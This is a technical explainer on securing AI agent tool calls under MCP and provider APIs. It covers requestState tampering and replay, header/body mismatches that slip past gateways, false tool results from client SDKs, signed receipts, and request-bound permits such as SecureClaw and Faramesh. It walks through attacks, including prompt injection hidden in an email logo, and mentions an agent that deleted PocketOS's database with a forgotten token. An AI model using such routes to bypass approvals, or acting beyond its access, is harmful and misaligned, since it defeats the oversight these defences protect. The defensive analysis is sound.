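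Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out some old drafts, and the model calls a tool named `delete_files` with the pattern `drafts/*`. The server finds three matching files, a, b and c, and wants the user to confirm. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the exchange works like this:

1. The client sends the tool call.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains the question ("Delete 3 files?") and a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to continue. This ends the request, so the server doesn't have to keep anything in memory.
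3. The client shows the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new request ID, together with the user's answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. Whichever instance receives this retry reads the state, deletes the files and returns a result of type `complete`.

The pattern alone wouldn't be enough for step 5, because someone might add a fourth file to the folder while the user is thinking. The state preserves the list of files the user was asked about.

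The specification has these rules for the client:

- It must return the exact value, and must not read or change it.
- It must not attach the value to any other request.

The rules for the server are longer:

- It may pause only tool calls, prompt requests and resource reads.
- It must treat the returned value as if an attacker controlled it.
- If the value influences authorisation, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect it against tampering and reject it if verification fails. It may omit this protection only if tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request.
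- It should include the caller's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request, and check all three.
- If a value may be used only once, the server must enforce that itself.
- It must not assume that the client will ever retry.

Only an honest client obeys the rules for clients, so the rules for servers have to work even when the client breaks its own. The accepted proposal by Roth and colleagues said that servers "should" encrypt the state if tampering was a concern, and it required them to tie any user-specific data to that user. The final text requires servers to protect consequential data against tampering, but says only that they "should" tie user-specific data to the user.

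### What a client could change

When Model Context Protocol announced the release candidate in May, its example of a pending deletion had this `requestState`:

`eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=`

This is base64, a way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode it without a key to get `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. Google's blog post used the same value. The example in the final specification instead has a placeholder for an encrypted value.

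*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains how a client could abuse such a value. The client decodes the text, changes the step to 2 and the file list to `/etc/passwd` (the list of user accounts on a Unix system), and encodes it again. If the server takes step 2 to mean that the user has agreed, it deletes the file without asking the user.

A hostile client gains very little by changing the step, because it could leave the step unchanged and answer "yes" itself. Changing the file list is more dangerous. The server may have checked on the first call that the pattern stays inside the user's folder. If it doesn't repeat that check on the retry, the client can delete a file that the user isn't allowed to delete.

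### Adding protections one at a time

A message authentication code over the state lets the server detect both changes, because an edited step or file name no longer matches the code. The client can still read the file names, so a server with confidential data should use *authenticated encryption*, which hides the contents and also detects changes. Neither method prevents a client from presenting an unaltered value in the wrong place.

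Körbächer warns that clients may copy `requestState` values into logs. A colleague who finds the user's value in a log could send it with their own credentials, and the server would accept it because it is genuine. To prevent this, the server puts the user's identity inside the protected data and compares it with the credentials on the retry.

A recent fault in MCP's Python SDK shows what happens without such a check. CraftedSignal's *MCP Python SDK Authentication Bypass Vulnerability (CVE-2026-52869)* (2026) describes how an attacker who obtained or guessed a session ID could send messages into somebody else's session, because the SDK didn't check who was presenting the ID. GitLab rates the severity 7.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.27.2 as the fix. OSV (2026) says the vulnerability was published on 15 July, two weeks before the new revision. It concerned the old sessions, but a server that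 accepts `requestState` without checking who sent it would have the same weakness.

The client could also attach the user's own value to a different call, such as one to delete `contracts/*`. A server that takes the pattern from the new call would then delete contracts after asking the user about drafts. The server can prevent this by including the tool's name and a digest of the arguments in the protected data. This request binding, which SecureClaw's permits also use, catches both hostile clients and buggy ones that mix up two pending calls.

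Without an expiry time, the client could save the value and use it next month, when the folder might contain new files with the same names. The Python SDK's default limit is ten minutes. It resets with each new question, so it limits the time for each answer, not the whole task. A supervisor who takes more than ten minutes to answer a question will have to start again.

### Why single use needs stored data

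Even with these protections, a client can send the same retry twice within ten minutes. For the three drafts this usually does no harm, because the files are already gone, but a refund tool could pay twice. Both retries have a valid code, the right user and arguments, and time left before expiry, so a server that checks only the request, its key and the clock will accept both. None of these shows that the first retry has already succeeded, so the server needs a record of it to refuse the second.

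Honest clients can also cause duplicates. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client doesn't know whether the refund went through, but the Model Context Protocol changelog requires it to send the request again under a new ID.

A server could enforce single use as follows:

1. When it asks the question, it puts a random ID in the protected state.
2. When the retry has passed the other checks, it writes the ID to a database that all instances share, using an operation that fails if the ID is already there.
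3. If the write succeeds, it makes the refund. If the write fails, it refuses.

The server has to record the ID before it issues the refund. Otherwise two simultaneous retries could both pass, as they could in ACLE-MCP's published algorithm. If the server crashes between the two steps, it has used up the approval without paying, and someone has to find out what happened and ask again, but this is safer than paying twice. The server can also store the outcome next to the ID and return it to an honest client that asks again.

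This is compatible with a stateless protocol, because an application can still have a database even though MCP no longer defines sessions. Only tools that would do harm if a call were repeated need this record.

### Carrying the state or a reference to it

The server can also keep the file list in its own database and give the client only a reference, such as `pending:7f3a9c21` in Körbächer's example. The client then can't read or edit the list, and the list can be any length. The server can cancel a pending deletion by removing the record. But it has to write a record for every question, even those nobody answers, and every server instance that might receive the retry needs access to the database. Single-use records need less storage and fewer writes, because each contains only a short ID and the server writes it only when an answer arrives.

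A bare reference needs protection too, because a client could substitute somebody else's. The eight hexadecimal digits in the example allow about 4.3 billion values, so an attacker who can send many requests might find one that is in use. For similar references that tools pass to the model, such as the ID of a shopping basket, Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime on servers without authentication. Servers with authentication should check on every call that the caller may use the reference.

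Körbächer prefers sending the state itself for small, short tasks, and a reference to it when the data is large, sensitive or likely to change while the user is thinking. For refunds, a reference is probably simpler, since the server already needs a database to enforce single use.

### What the SDKs do by default

Developers who use MCP's official SDKs get very different amounts of protection unless they configure it themselves.

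In Python, the high-level `MCPServer` class encrypts the state and ties it to the caller, the request and an expiry time, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. The low-level `Server` class sends the state exactly as the developer wrote it. The Ruby SDK also sends it as written unless the developer supplies a key, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. Protection is also optional in TypeScript, where the beta guide, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, describes a helper that signs the state but doesn't encrypt it.

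Even the Python defaults have gaps. If a gateway checks the user's login before the request reaches the SDK, the SDK has no identity to tie the state to, and it skips the caller check unless the developer supplies an identity. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* checks the expiry time, tool, arguments and caller, but it keeps no record of used values, so developers have to enforce single use themselves. The default key exists only in one process's memory, so a retry that reaches another instance fails closed until the developer configures a shared key.

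Some of the official sample code would be dangerous in a tool that deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, which documents a pre-release version of the C# SDK, sometimes uses just the text `step-2` as the state, which any client could send in its first request. One low-level Python sample creates a database as soon as the request contains an answer, without checking the state. Encrypting the state doesn't help there, because the client can omit it and answer a question the server never asked. These samples only ask for harmless details such as a name or a region, but developers often copy samples. Python's high-level class is safer because the developer declares the question and the SDK ties each answer to the question's exact wording.

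There doesn't seem to be a public audit of these implementations yet.

### When headers and body disagree

Since the July revision, the client also copies the request type and the tool's name from the body into two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so a gateway can apply rules without reading the body.

Suppose the shop's gateway lets anyone call `list_orders` but blocks `issue_refund` unless a supervisor has approved it. A hostile client could put `list_orders` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. The gateway would read the header and let the request through, then the server would read the body and pay the refund. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers includes similar examples, such as a client that names another customer in the header to avoid a rate limit.

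Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must refuse the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. The gateway depends on this check, so if the shop's gateway sits in front of another company's server, the shop should test that the server refuses such requests, or have the gateway read the body itself.

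Older versions of the protocol don't require the comparison. A client could claim to use one of them, or leave out the version header, and then send a false tool name. The specification advises gateways that enforce rules based on these headers to reject requests that declare an older version or none, which also blocks honest clients that haven't updated.

A server can also ask clients to copy individual arguments into headers, which would let the gateway apply the 100-euro limit. MCP allows this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for the `number` type that a developer might use for 149.50 euros. The shop would have to express the refund as 14,950 cents.

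Matching headers only show that the gateway and the server are processing the same request. The client wrote both copies, so if the request names a customer account, the server still has to check that the caller is allowed to use that account.

### An answer without a person

If the returned state passes every check, the server has confirmed that it sent this question, that the same caller has returned with the same tool and arguments, and that the time limit hasn't passed. With a stored record, it can also confirm that nobody has used the approval before. The client puts the user's answer in a separate field, `inputResponses`, after the server has protected the state.

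The sample client in the Python documentation has a function that is supposed to ask the user, but it immediately returns `accept` and a fixed region. This is reasonable in a sample or an automated test, but the contractor's dishonest employee could use the same few lines to approve every refund. A hostile client could also show the supervisor a different question, such as "Refresh the order list?", and return the click as approval for the refund. Python's check on the question's wording wouldn't detect this, because it covers the question the server sent, not the text on the screen.

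The server can still use `requestState` to connect a paused call to an approval obtained elsewhere. In URL mode, the user answers on the server's own web page. The July revision removed the identifier linking that page to the call, and servers now put their own identifier in `requestState`. For the 150-euro refund, the supervisor would approve or reject the refund on such a page, and the shop's server would record the decision under that identifier. When the contractor's client retries the call, the server looks up the decision in its own records and ignores anything the client reports about it.

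## Tool results sent back to a model provider: reports that may be false

A model provider can't protect tool results the way an MCP server can protect its `requestState`, which the server wrote itself, because the client writes the tool results. The provider sends a proposed call, such as a refund of 150 euros on order 881, and later receives text that is supposed to describe what happened.

### The same result from different events

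OpenAI's *Function calling* gives refunds as one example of what a tool can do. The application typically returns the result as a string, in any format the developer likes. In the guide's example, the model then tells the user "I've sent that email to Bob", with only that string as evidence.

Suppose the contractor's client SDK returns "refund confirmed" for order 881. Several things could have happened besides the refund:

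- The SDK ran something else. A bug might have refunded the previous order in the queue, or the dishonest employee might have sent the money to a friend.
- The SDK ran nothing. A developer might have left in a test function that always returns "refund confirmed".
- The payment service refused the refund, and the employee changed the refusal into a confirmation so that the customer would stop writing.

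A false report of failure can also cost money, because the model may then request a second refund. OpenAI's *Functions* covers the same kind of tool in the Agents API, where OpenAI runs the agent's loop. It advises developers to store the results of functions with side effects and, if a result is missing, to check what happened before running the function again. The server's session lists the calls that still need a result, but the client sets the `success` field to "true" or "false".

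The model is a poor check on such reports. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results, which helps against prompt injection. But "refund confirmed" isn't an instruction, and it matches what a successful refund would return. The model then tells the customer that the money is on its way, and anyone at the shop who later reviews the conversation sees what looks like a completed refund.

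### Which parts of a conversation the provider protects

With Anthropic's API, the client normally sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's own earlier messages. OpenAI's API also allows this. In an example in OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the developer writes both sides of a knock-knock joke, including the assistant's "Who's there?", and sends them as history. The client may therefore have written text that is labelled as the model's.

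The model's reasoning has the strongest protection. Claude models return it in *thinking blocks*, each with a `signature` field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the client sends a block back, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A client that returns a tool result must include the complete, unmodified thinking blocks that came with the tool call.

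On newer models, Anthropic also ties each block to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the block fails what Anthropic calls the prefix check, and the API may reject the request. The check applies to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for several other models. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the company introduced the check to make distillation harder.

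The check also makes it harder for the client to revise a tool result. Tool results are among the earlier messages that the model's reasoning depends on, so if the client later changes "refund confirmed" to "refund refused", any reasoning that followed it fails the check. But the check does not detect a result that was already false when the client first sent it.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as removing a customer's personal data, so the API lets them choose to have it drop the reasoning that fails the check and answer without it. The response lists the dropped blocks. The check therefore protects Claude's reasoning from use in an altered conversation, but it doesn't guarantee that the conversation is a true record.

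OpenAI can also return reasoning in encrypted form for developers who don't store conversations on its servers. Those who do store them can use the Conversations API, or send only the new input with the ID of the previous response. OpenAI then reads the earlier messages, tool calls and tool outputs from its own records. It keeps responses for 30 days by default, and items in a conversation object for longer. But if an organisation has Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI stores, OpenAI treats the storage setting for responses as off.

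OpenAI can use the stored history to verify what the model requested and what the client reported. If the contractor claims that the model requested a refund on order 818, OpenAI can look up the call and see that it was for order 881. However, the client's report is still OpenAI's only evidence that the refund was issued.

| Part of the conversation | Protection | What the provider can verify |
|---|---|---|
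| Claude's reasoning, returned by the client | Signature, plus the prefix check on newer models | Claude generated it and, with the prefix check, nothing before it has changed |
| Earlier messages sent by the client | None of their own | The client sent this text |
| Earlier messages stored by the provider | The provider keeps its own copy | What the model wrote and what the client sent |
| Call ID | The provider creates it | Which call the client says a result belongs to |
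| Result of a client-run tool | None when it first arrives | The client sent this text |

Call IDs mainly help catch bugs. Anthropic gives every tool call a unique ID, so a server can detect a result with an unknown ID. If the model requests two refunds at once and the SDK swaps their results, both IDs are still valid, so checking them doesn't reveal the swap.

### Tools that the provider runs or calls

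A provider has better evidence if the client never handles the result. Anthropic runs a few tools itself, such as web search, and the developer can read their results but has no step in which to replace them.

A provider can also call a tool server that someone else runs. In OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for developers, the contractor can supply the address of the shop's MCP server. OpenAI then sends the `issue_refund` call to that server, adds the answer to the model's context, and records the arguments and output together in an `mcp_call` item. Because the call doesn't pass through the contractor's SDK, the SDK can't change the refund amount or the server's answer in transit.

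| | Function run by the client | Remote MCP server called by the provider | Provider's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the request | Client SDK | Provider | Provider |
| Who supplies the result | Client SDK | MCP server | Provider |
| What the provider can't verify | Whether anything ran | Whether the server's answer is true | Whether outside sources, such as web pages, are accurate |

How much this helps depends on who runs the MCP server, because the developer chooses the address. If the contractor enters the address of its own server, that server can falsely return "refund confirmed" as easily as the SDK could. OpenAI recommends using servers hosted by the company that provides the service, such as Stripe's own server for payments, over copies run by third parties. It recommends this to protect the developer's data, but following the advice also produces better evidence about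 payments.

Where the connection starts also matters. OpenAI's *MCP connections* says that in the Agents API, OpenAI's servers make the connection by default, but the developer can have it start from the session's environment, which may be the developer's own machine. In that case the call and the answer pass through a machine that the contractor controls.

If OpenAI makes the connection, the developer can also store the credential in a vault at OpenAI, where code written by the agent can't read it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database couldn't have reached a token in such a vault. But if the contractor keeps another copy of the credential, the employee can still call the shop's server directly, and OpenAI will have no record of the call.

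### Approval settings at the provider

A provider that makes the tool call itself can also hold it back. By default, OpenAI returns an approval request before it sends anything to a remote MCP server, and makes the call only after the application answers. Each approval covers one call. The developer can turn off approvals for chosen tools or the whole server, and can limit which of the server's tools are available to the model.

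Anthropic has similar settings in Managed Agents, its own service for running the agent loop. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three:

- `always_allow` runs the tool without asking. It is the default for Anthropic's built-in tools.
- `always_ask` pauses the session until the client answers. It is the default for tools on MCP servers.
- `auto` has Anthropic's server evaluate each call and then run it, refuse it or ask.

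Under `auto`, the client can't override a refusal. If the contractor's application tries to approve the refused call, the API returns an error. This improves on Claude Code's deny rules because a faulty SDK can't skip the refusal. The component that refuses the call is also the one that would have made it, and it doesn't run on the contractor's machine.

The evaluation still depends partly on the client. Anthropic's server uses messages that the client labels as the user's to help judge what the user wants, and these messages can lead it to allow a call it would otherwise refuse. An application that forwards a customer's email as a user message therefore gives the customer some influence over which calls are allowed.

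As with MCP's elicitation, the approval comes from the contractor's application, so neither provider can verify that a person gave it. Anthropic's policies don't cover custom tools, which run in the developer's own application. If the contractor defines `issue_refund` as a custom tool, the contractor's application controls whether it runs.

Moving tools to a provider has drawbacks. The provider sees more of the shop's data, and Managed Agents isn't eligible for Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement. Some tools also need files or programs that exist only on the developer's computer.

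### Signed receipts from the service that acted

In the refund example, the payment company knows whether the money moved, but the contractor's SDK sits between it and the model provider. A *signed receipt* carries the payment company's answer through the SDK in a form that the SDK can't alter undetected:

1. The payment service creates a key pair and publishes the public key.
2. When a refund request arrives, the service puts it into canonical form and computes its digest.
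3. After processing the refund, it signs a receipt that contains the digest, the outcome and the time.
4. The contractor's SDK includes the receipt in the tool result.
5. The model provider, the shop or an auditor checks the signature with the public key, computes the digest of the request they expected and compares the two.

If the service refunded order 818, the digest won't match a request for order 881. If it refused, the employee can't turn the refusal into a confirmation. The verifier must get the public key from somewhere other than the contractor, who could otherwise supply their own key. Ordinary code has to check the signature, since a language model can't reliably do so by reading it.

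A digest of the request sent to the payment service usually won't match a digest of the model's call to `issue_refund`, because the SDK translates the call into the service's own format, with different field names and perhaps an amount in cents. The payment service could instead sign the order number, amount and currency as separate fields, which the verifier can compare with the model's call. The service should also include a unique ID from the request. Otherwise the SDK could present last week's receipt for a partial refund as proof of a second one on the same order.

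A client can also withhold a receipt. If the employee takes the money and reports "refund refused", the verifier won't notice a missing signature unless it expects refusals to be signed too. The payment service could sign refusals and number its receipts, so that a shop that received only receipts 56 and 58 would know to ask about 57. Even then, a receipt proves only that the payment service made the statement, which will be wrong if the service's own records are wrong.

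### Signed labels on tool results

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) uses signed tool results to contain prompt injection. In the paper's attack, someone hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. Text filters miss it because they don't read the image. Later one of the agent's tools extracts the hidden text, and other agents treat it as ordinary output.

Their defence runs in an *MCP layer*, a component that every tool call is supposed to pass through. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text:

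1. When a tool extracts hidden or encoded content, for example by reading text from an image, the layer labels the output untrusted. Anything computed from that output gets the same label.
2. The layer computes a message authentication code over the output, the tool's name, the label, the origin and the IDs of the inputs.
3. It saves this record in a ledger that the agents can't edit, and gives the agent an ID for it. It also notes that untrusted content has entered that agent's context.
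4. Before a critical call, such as sending an email or making a payment, a check looks up the call's inputs in the ledger, then the inputs to those, and so on. It blocks the call if a code is wrong, a record is missing or untrusted content is involved. Untrusted content anywhere in the agent's context is enough to block the call.

Some legitimate tasks need extracted text, such as an invoice number read from a scan. A person or a policy can clear that one value, and the layer records the clearance.

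The researchers tested 24 hidden instructions, combining three hiding methods with eight ways of disguising the text. With no defence, all 24 attacks leaked secrets. A keyword scanner and a pattern matcher each let 15 through. The full system stopped all 24, but so did a simpler tracker that labelled the same content without signing anything, so labels were enough within one trusted system.

The signature mattered when an untrusted agent relayed a label to a verifier that couldn't consult the ledger. Without the signature, a forged "trusted" label got through. The ledger stopped a different attack, in which a compromised agent presented a genuine trusted value unrelated to the call and left out the untrusted one. A signature check alone would have allowed that call, because the value presented was genuine and its signature was valid.

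Signing and checking a record took about 17 microseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a typical tool call. The tests were small, with one logo, one small model and three legitimate tasks. More varied wording probably wouldn't change the result, since the check doesn't use the text. But when the researchers left an extraction tool off the list, the attack through that tool succeeded.

The main problem for a server that distrusts the client is that the check runs in the client. The server's tool handler signs the result, and Yocam and colleagues place the check in the tool-dispatch path, just before the call executes. Their threat model assumes that nobody can bypass the check, but the contractor's employee could delete it, and the signed labels would then have no effect. It is also unclear how a check in the client could recompute the codes, because the signing key never leaves the server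 process.

The researchers suggest public-key signatures for systems spread over several machines. The payment company could then verify labels in front of its own service, where the employee can't remove the check. It would still need the ledger, or some other record the contractor can't edit, to detect content that the client left out. Unlike a receipt, a label shows where a piece of text came from, so a false "refund confirmed" from a trusted tool would carry a valid trusted label.

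### Editing a local file

All of these methods work only if a component outside the client's control takes part in the action. Editing a file on the contractor's computer doesn't require such a component. Anthropic publishes standard schemas for tools that edit files and run shell commands, but the developer's application runs those tools.

Suppose the shop asks the contractor to delete an exported customer list from a laptop. The model proposes the deletion, the SDK returns "file deleted", and the provider has no way to confirm it. The model can ask to see the folder's contents, which would reveal a deletion that failed because of a bug. But the same SDK reports those contents, and a hostile SDK can leave the file out. Even attestation of the SDK wouldn't rule out that someone had copied the customer list to a USB stick.

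A server can't prevent a local action either. The provider can close the account or decline to produce the tool call, and the shop can withhold data and credentials, but an employee can still delete or change a file by hand. The shop's best protection is not to send the customer list to the laptop.

Some local actions affect others only through a later step that isn't local. If the agent edits the support application's code on a laptop, the shop is unaffected until somebody deploys the change. The shop can require all changes to go through a repository on its own server. There it can inspect the code it receives and run its own tests, so it doesn't need a true account of how the edit was made.

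### What a client's log is worth

A client's log can contain details that no server has, such as the text of the approval prompt or the file that a symbolic link led to. If the client is honest, its log is often the best record available. But a hostile client can write anything in the log, and a buggy one may repeat its mistake there. For example, an SDK that mistakes the refund service's error for a success will probably write "success" in both the log and the tool result.

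Developers can make later changes detectable with a *hash chain*. Each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it:

`digest 40 = SHA-256(digest 39 + entry 40)`

Changing entry 12 changes its digest and every digest after it. But SHA-256 needs no secret, so the owner of the log can edit entry 12 and recompute those digests. Someone other than the owner therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest digest. If the contractor sends it to the shop every hour, the shop can later detect any change to the entries that digest covers. The employee still has up to an hour to rewrite new entries before the next digest is sent.

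Even with a witness, a hash chain doesn't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an action that nobody logged. An employee who issues a refund from a separate program leaves the log intact. The shop can find that refund by comparing the log with the payment company's ledger, which might show 41 refunds where the log has 40. The shop has no second record to compare for the customer list on the laptop.

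## SecureClaw: approval bound to one exact request

Comparing a client's log with the payment company's ledger reveals an unapproved refund only after the money has moved. To stop the refund beforehand, a server has to connect the approval to the payment. Request binding does this, because a request with a different amount or recipient doesn't match the approval. European rules already require something similar for remote payments. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

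Agent software often doesn't bind an approval to one exact request. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms from popular agent frameworks, and in four of them somebody could still change the call after the user approved it.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a research system from TU Berlin, applies request binding on the assumption that an attacker controls all the software around the model. It is one of the most thorough tests of the idea so far. It is unrelated to Adversa AI's security tool of the same name (Help Net Security, 2026).

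### The components

Ma and Schmid use the word *runtime* for the model and the software that runs it, which includes the client SDK. They don't trust any of it. They do trust four other components, and in the refund example the shop would run all four on its own servers:

- The *gateway* receives proposals from the runtime and adds the facts that the runtime must not supply itself.
- The *policy engine* decides whether to allow a request and issues the permit.
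- The *executor* checks the permit and carries out the action. It alone holds the credential for the payment service.
- The *handle store* keeps confidential data that the runtime can refer to but not read.

In the first section, the contractor's machine held the payment credential. Here it holds nothing that the payment service would accept.

### From proposal to payment

Ma and Schmid call their protocol *preview–commit*, because the runtime first submits a request for a decision (the preview) and only later asks the executor to carry it out (the commit). The refund of 150 euros would go through like this:

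1. The client SDK proposes the action `issue_refund` with its inputs, which are order 881 and an amount of 15,000 cents in euros.
2. The gateway adds the caller, the session and the context. The full request, written ρ, now has five parts: (intent, caller, session, inputs, context).
3. The gateway writes ρ in canonical form and computes its digest:

   `h = HMAC-SHA256(k_bind, Canon(ρ))`

4. The policy engine applies the shop's rules and returns a permit that contains h and the decision.
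5. The refund is above 100 euros, so a supervisor has to confirm it. The confirmation is a token for the same action ID and the same digest.
6. The client SDK sends the request, the permit and the token to the executor.
7. The executor computes h again from the request it has received, compares it with the h in the permit and makes its other checks. If they all pass, it pays the refund, and otherwise it refuses.

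HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The gateway and the executor know the key `k_bind`, but the runtime doesn't. A plain SHA-256 digest would also detect a changed amount, but the key prevents a client from using the digest to test guesses about fields it isn't allowed to see, such as a bank account number. The policy engine protects the permit with another authentication code under a separate key, so the client can't forge or edit a permit.

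### A permit for order 881

With invented values, the request would look like this:

| Part of the request | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | `issue_refund` | Client SDK |
| Caller | contractor-17 | Gateway, from the login |
| Session | s-4402 | Gateway, from the connection |
| Inputs | Order 881, 15,000 cents, EUR | Client SDK |
| Context | Pay to the card that bought order 881; order record, version 3; refund policy, version 12; supervisor must confirm | Gateway, from the shop's records |

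And this is the permit:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action ID | act-9071 |
| Program ID | refund-rules |
| Digest | h, computed from the request above |
| Time | Valid from 10:00 to 10:05 |
| Decision | Allow |
| Authentication code | Covers all the fields above |

Other designs use much the same fields. In *AGATE* (2026), for instance, an approval covers a request digest, a session, an expiry time and a number of remaining uses.

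The contractor's dishonest employee can now try to get more out of this permit than the supervisor agreed to.

| What the client does | What the executor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything unchanged | All checks pass | Pays 150 euros |
| Changes the amount to 1,500 euros | The new digest differs from the one in the permit | Refuses |
| Changes the recipient to a friend's card | The new digest differs | Refuses |
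| Sends the same permit again | Its record shows act-9071 as used | Refuses |
| Uses the permit in another session | The session is part of the request, so the digest differs | Refuses |
| Sends the permit at 10:06 | The time is outside the permit's limits | Refuses |
| Rewrites the expiry time as 11:00 | The permit's authentication code no longer fits | Refuses |

The executor detects both the changed amount and the changed recipient with one comparison. The same comparison would detect a changed currency, so the executor doesn't need a separate rule for each field.

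The session check works only if the executor takes the session's name from a connection that the shop has authenticated. If it took the name from the client's message, the employee could copy s-4402 from the original request, and the digest would match.

The executor needs a stored record to refuse the repeated permit, as an MCP server does for a single-use `requestState`. A later section covers retries after a failure and permits that pass through several components.

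Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that instead stores the full request when the client proposes it and runs the stored copy after approval. To commit, the client only has to send an ID. If it also sends arguments that differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses the call. This design is easier to implement correctly because the gateway doesn't have to rebuild the request from the client's message, but it has to store every pending request, including those nobody approves.

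### Which fields the server must fill in

A digest protects the values in it whether or not they are true. If the contractor's SDK could supply the caller, the employee could enter the name of the shop's finance manager, and the permit would match that false request exactly. The gateway therefore takes the caller and session from the login, and the policy version and the order's state from the shop's own database.

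The recipient of a refund is easy to determine, because the shop can look up the card that paid for order 881 and ignore any card the client names. The recipient of an email is much harder, because often only the model, which has just worked out whom to write to, can propose an address. The permit still prevents the address from changing after the preview, but SecureClaw's policy has to check whether the proposed address was right.

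### One written form for equal requests

These two JSON texts describe the same refund, but without a canonical form they would have different digests:

`{"order": 881, "amount_cents": 15000, "currency": "EUR"}`

`{"currency":"EUR","amount_cents":15000,"order":881}`

If the gateway received the first and the executor the second, the executor would refuse a refund that nobody had altered. Kodathala and colleagues use a published canonical form, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785). It sorts the fields by name and removes unnecessary spaces, so both texts become:

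`{"amount_cents":15000,"currency":"EUR","order":881}`

The same number can produce different digests because programming languages write numbers differently. Python writes 150.0 where JavaScript writes 150. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to exact actions, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers and found that three would give a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The mismatch fails closed, so at worst the executor refuses a legitimate refund. Expressing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

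A canonical form can also remove too much. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes another system that issues permits for canonical requests. In its example, one version of an email has a space after the word "ok", and the canonical form drops it. This is mostly harmless in an email, but a space can change the meaning of a password or file name, and a single permit would then cover two different actions. This error can let an unapproved action through, which makes it more dangerous than the one with decimal numbers.

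File paths are harder still, because a symbolic link can lead to different files at different times. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway follows links before it computes the digest, but this works only when the executor runs on the same machine. Ma and Schmid have the gateway include a version identifier for any object that might change.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ma and Schmid prove a theorem about the commit step. The attacker in the proof controls the runtime, can ask for any number of permits, and can send the executor any request together with any permit. The attacker wins if the executor ever does one of these things:

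- It accepts a request without an "allow" decision from the policy engine.
- It accepts a request that differs from the one the policy engine allowed.
- It accepts the same action ID twice.

The theorem limits the probability of a win:

`P(win) ≤ P(attacker forges an authentication code) + P(two different requests share a digest)`

Both terms are tiny. If the digest behaves like a random 256-bit number, the chance that any two of a trillion requests share one is less than 1 in 10^50. An attacker will therefore look for a false assumption, and the theorem has several:

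- The gateway, the policy engine and the executor are honest.
- The gateway and the executor use the same canonical form, and it includes every field that can change the outcome.
- If an action needs confirmation, the confirmation covers that action ID and digest.
- The clocks roughly agree.
- The executor checks and records the action ID in one indivisible step, and the record survives a crash.
- No route to the action avoids the executor.

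The assumption about routes probably fails most often in practice. Suppose the shop installs SecureClaw but forgets to cancel the contractor's old payment credential. The employee then calls the payment service directly, without a permit. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did much the same with a token from a forgotten file. The shop would also have to find out who can issue refunds through the payment company's website, and whether any older program still has a key. Ma and Schmid advise operators to keep an explicit list of every API that can act on the outside world.

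A system that checks a call's arguments still has to control how the call reaches the API. Some tools, such as one that sends a prepared message, take no arguments to check. And a client that can reach the API directly can skip the check.

SecureClaw also concentrates trust in a few servers. If an attacker takes over the executor, SecureClaw can no longer prevent unauthorised actions. A corrupt gateway can give the policy engine a misleading request to approve. The shop is still better off than if it had to trust every laptop at the contractor's office, because it controls these servers and can audit them.

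The permit is weak evidence in a dispute because it uses a message authentication code, so the shop could have created the permit itself. Kodathala and colleagues examined this choice in a formal model by replacing the user's digital signature with a shared-key code. Effect binding and single use still held, but a third party could no longer verify who had approved what.

### Where Faramesh puts the check

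Faramesh resembles the commit half of SecureClaw. A component called the governor puts the proposed action into canonical form, hashes it and decides whether to issue a signed permit. The tool is supposed to reject any call without a permit for that hash. The governor doesn't carry the data or perform the action, so the protection depends on the tool checking the permit.

Fatmi describes several ways to install Faramesh. In the SDK-only version, the governor runs inside the agent's runtime. This is fast but, as Fatmi acknowledges, "assumes host integrity". The contractor's employee could delete the governor along with the approval prompt. If the governor runs on the shop's server and the payment service verifies its permits, the employee can't avoid either. Whether Faramesh protects the shop from a hostile client therefore depends on how it is installed, although Fatmi writes that the choice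 doesn't affect the meaning of the authorisation rules.

Fatmi tested repeated requests more heavily than Ma and Schmid did. When 64 workers sent the same request a million times in total, the action never ran twice for one approval. But Faramesh marks the action's hash as used, while SecureClaw marks the ID of a single permit. If a shop owes a customer two separate refunds of 20 euros on the same order, in SecureClaw it issues two permits with different action IDs. In Faramesh, the second refund could look like a repeat of the first unless the policy allows repeats or the request's context differs.

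Fatmi's reported "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation is hard to interpret. By Fatmi's formula, it means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit, yet none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced, but a deliberate fault shouldn't cause an execution in a system that fails closed.

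### Keeping secrets out of the runtime

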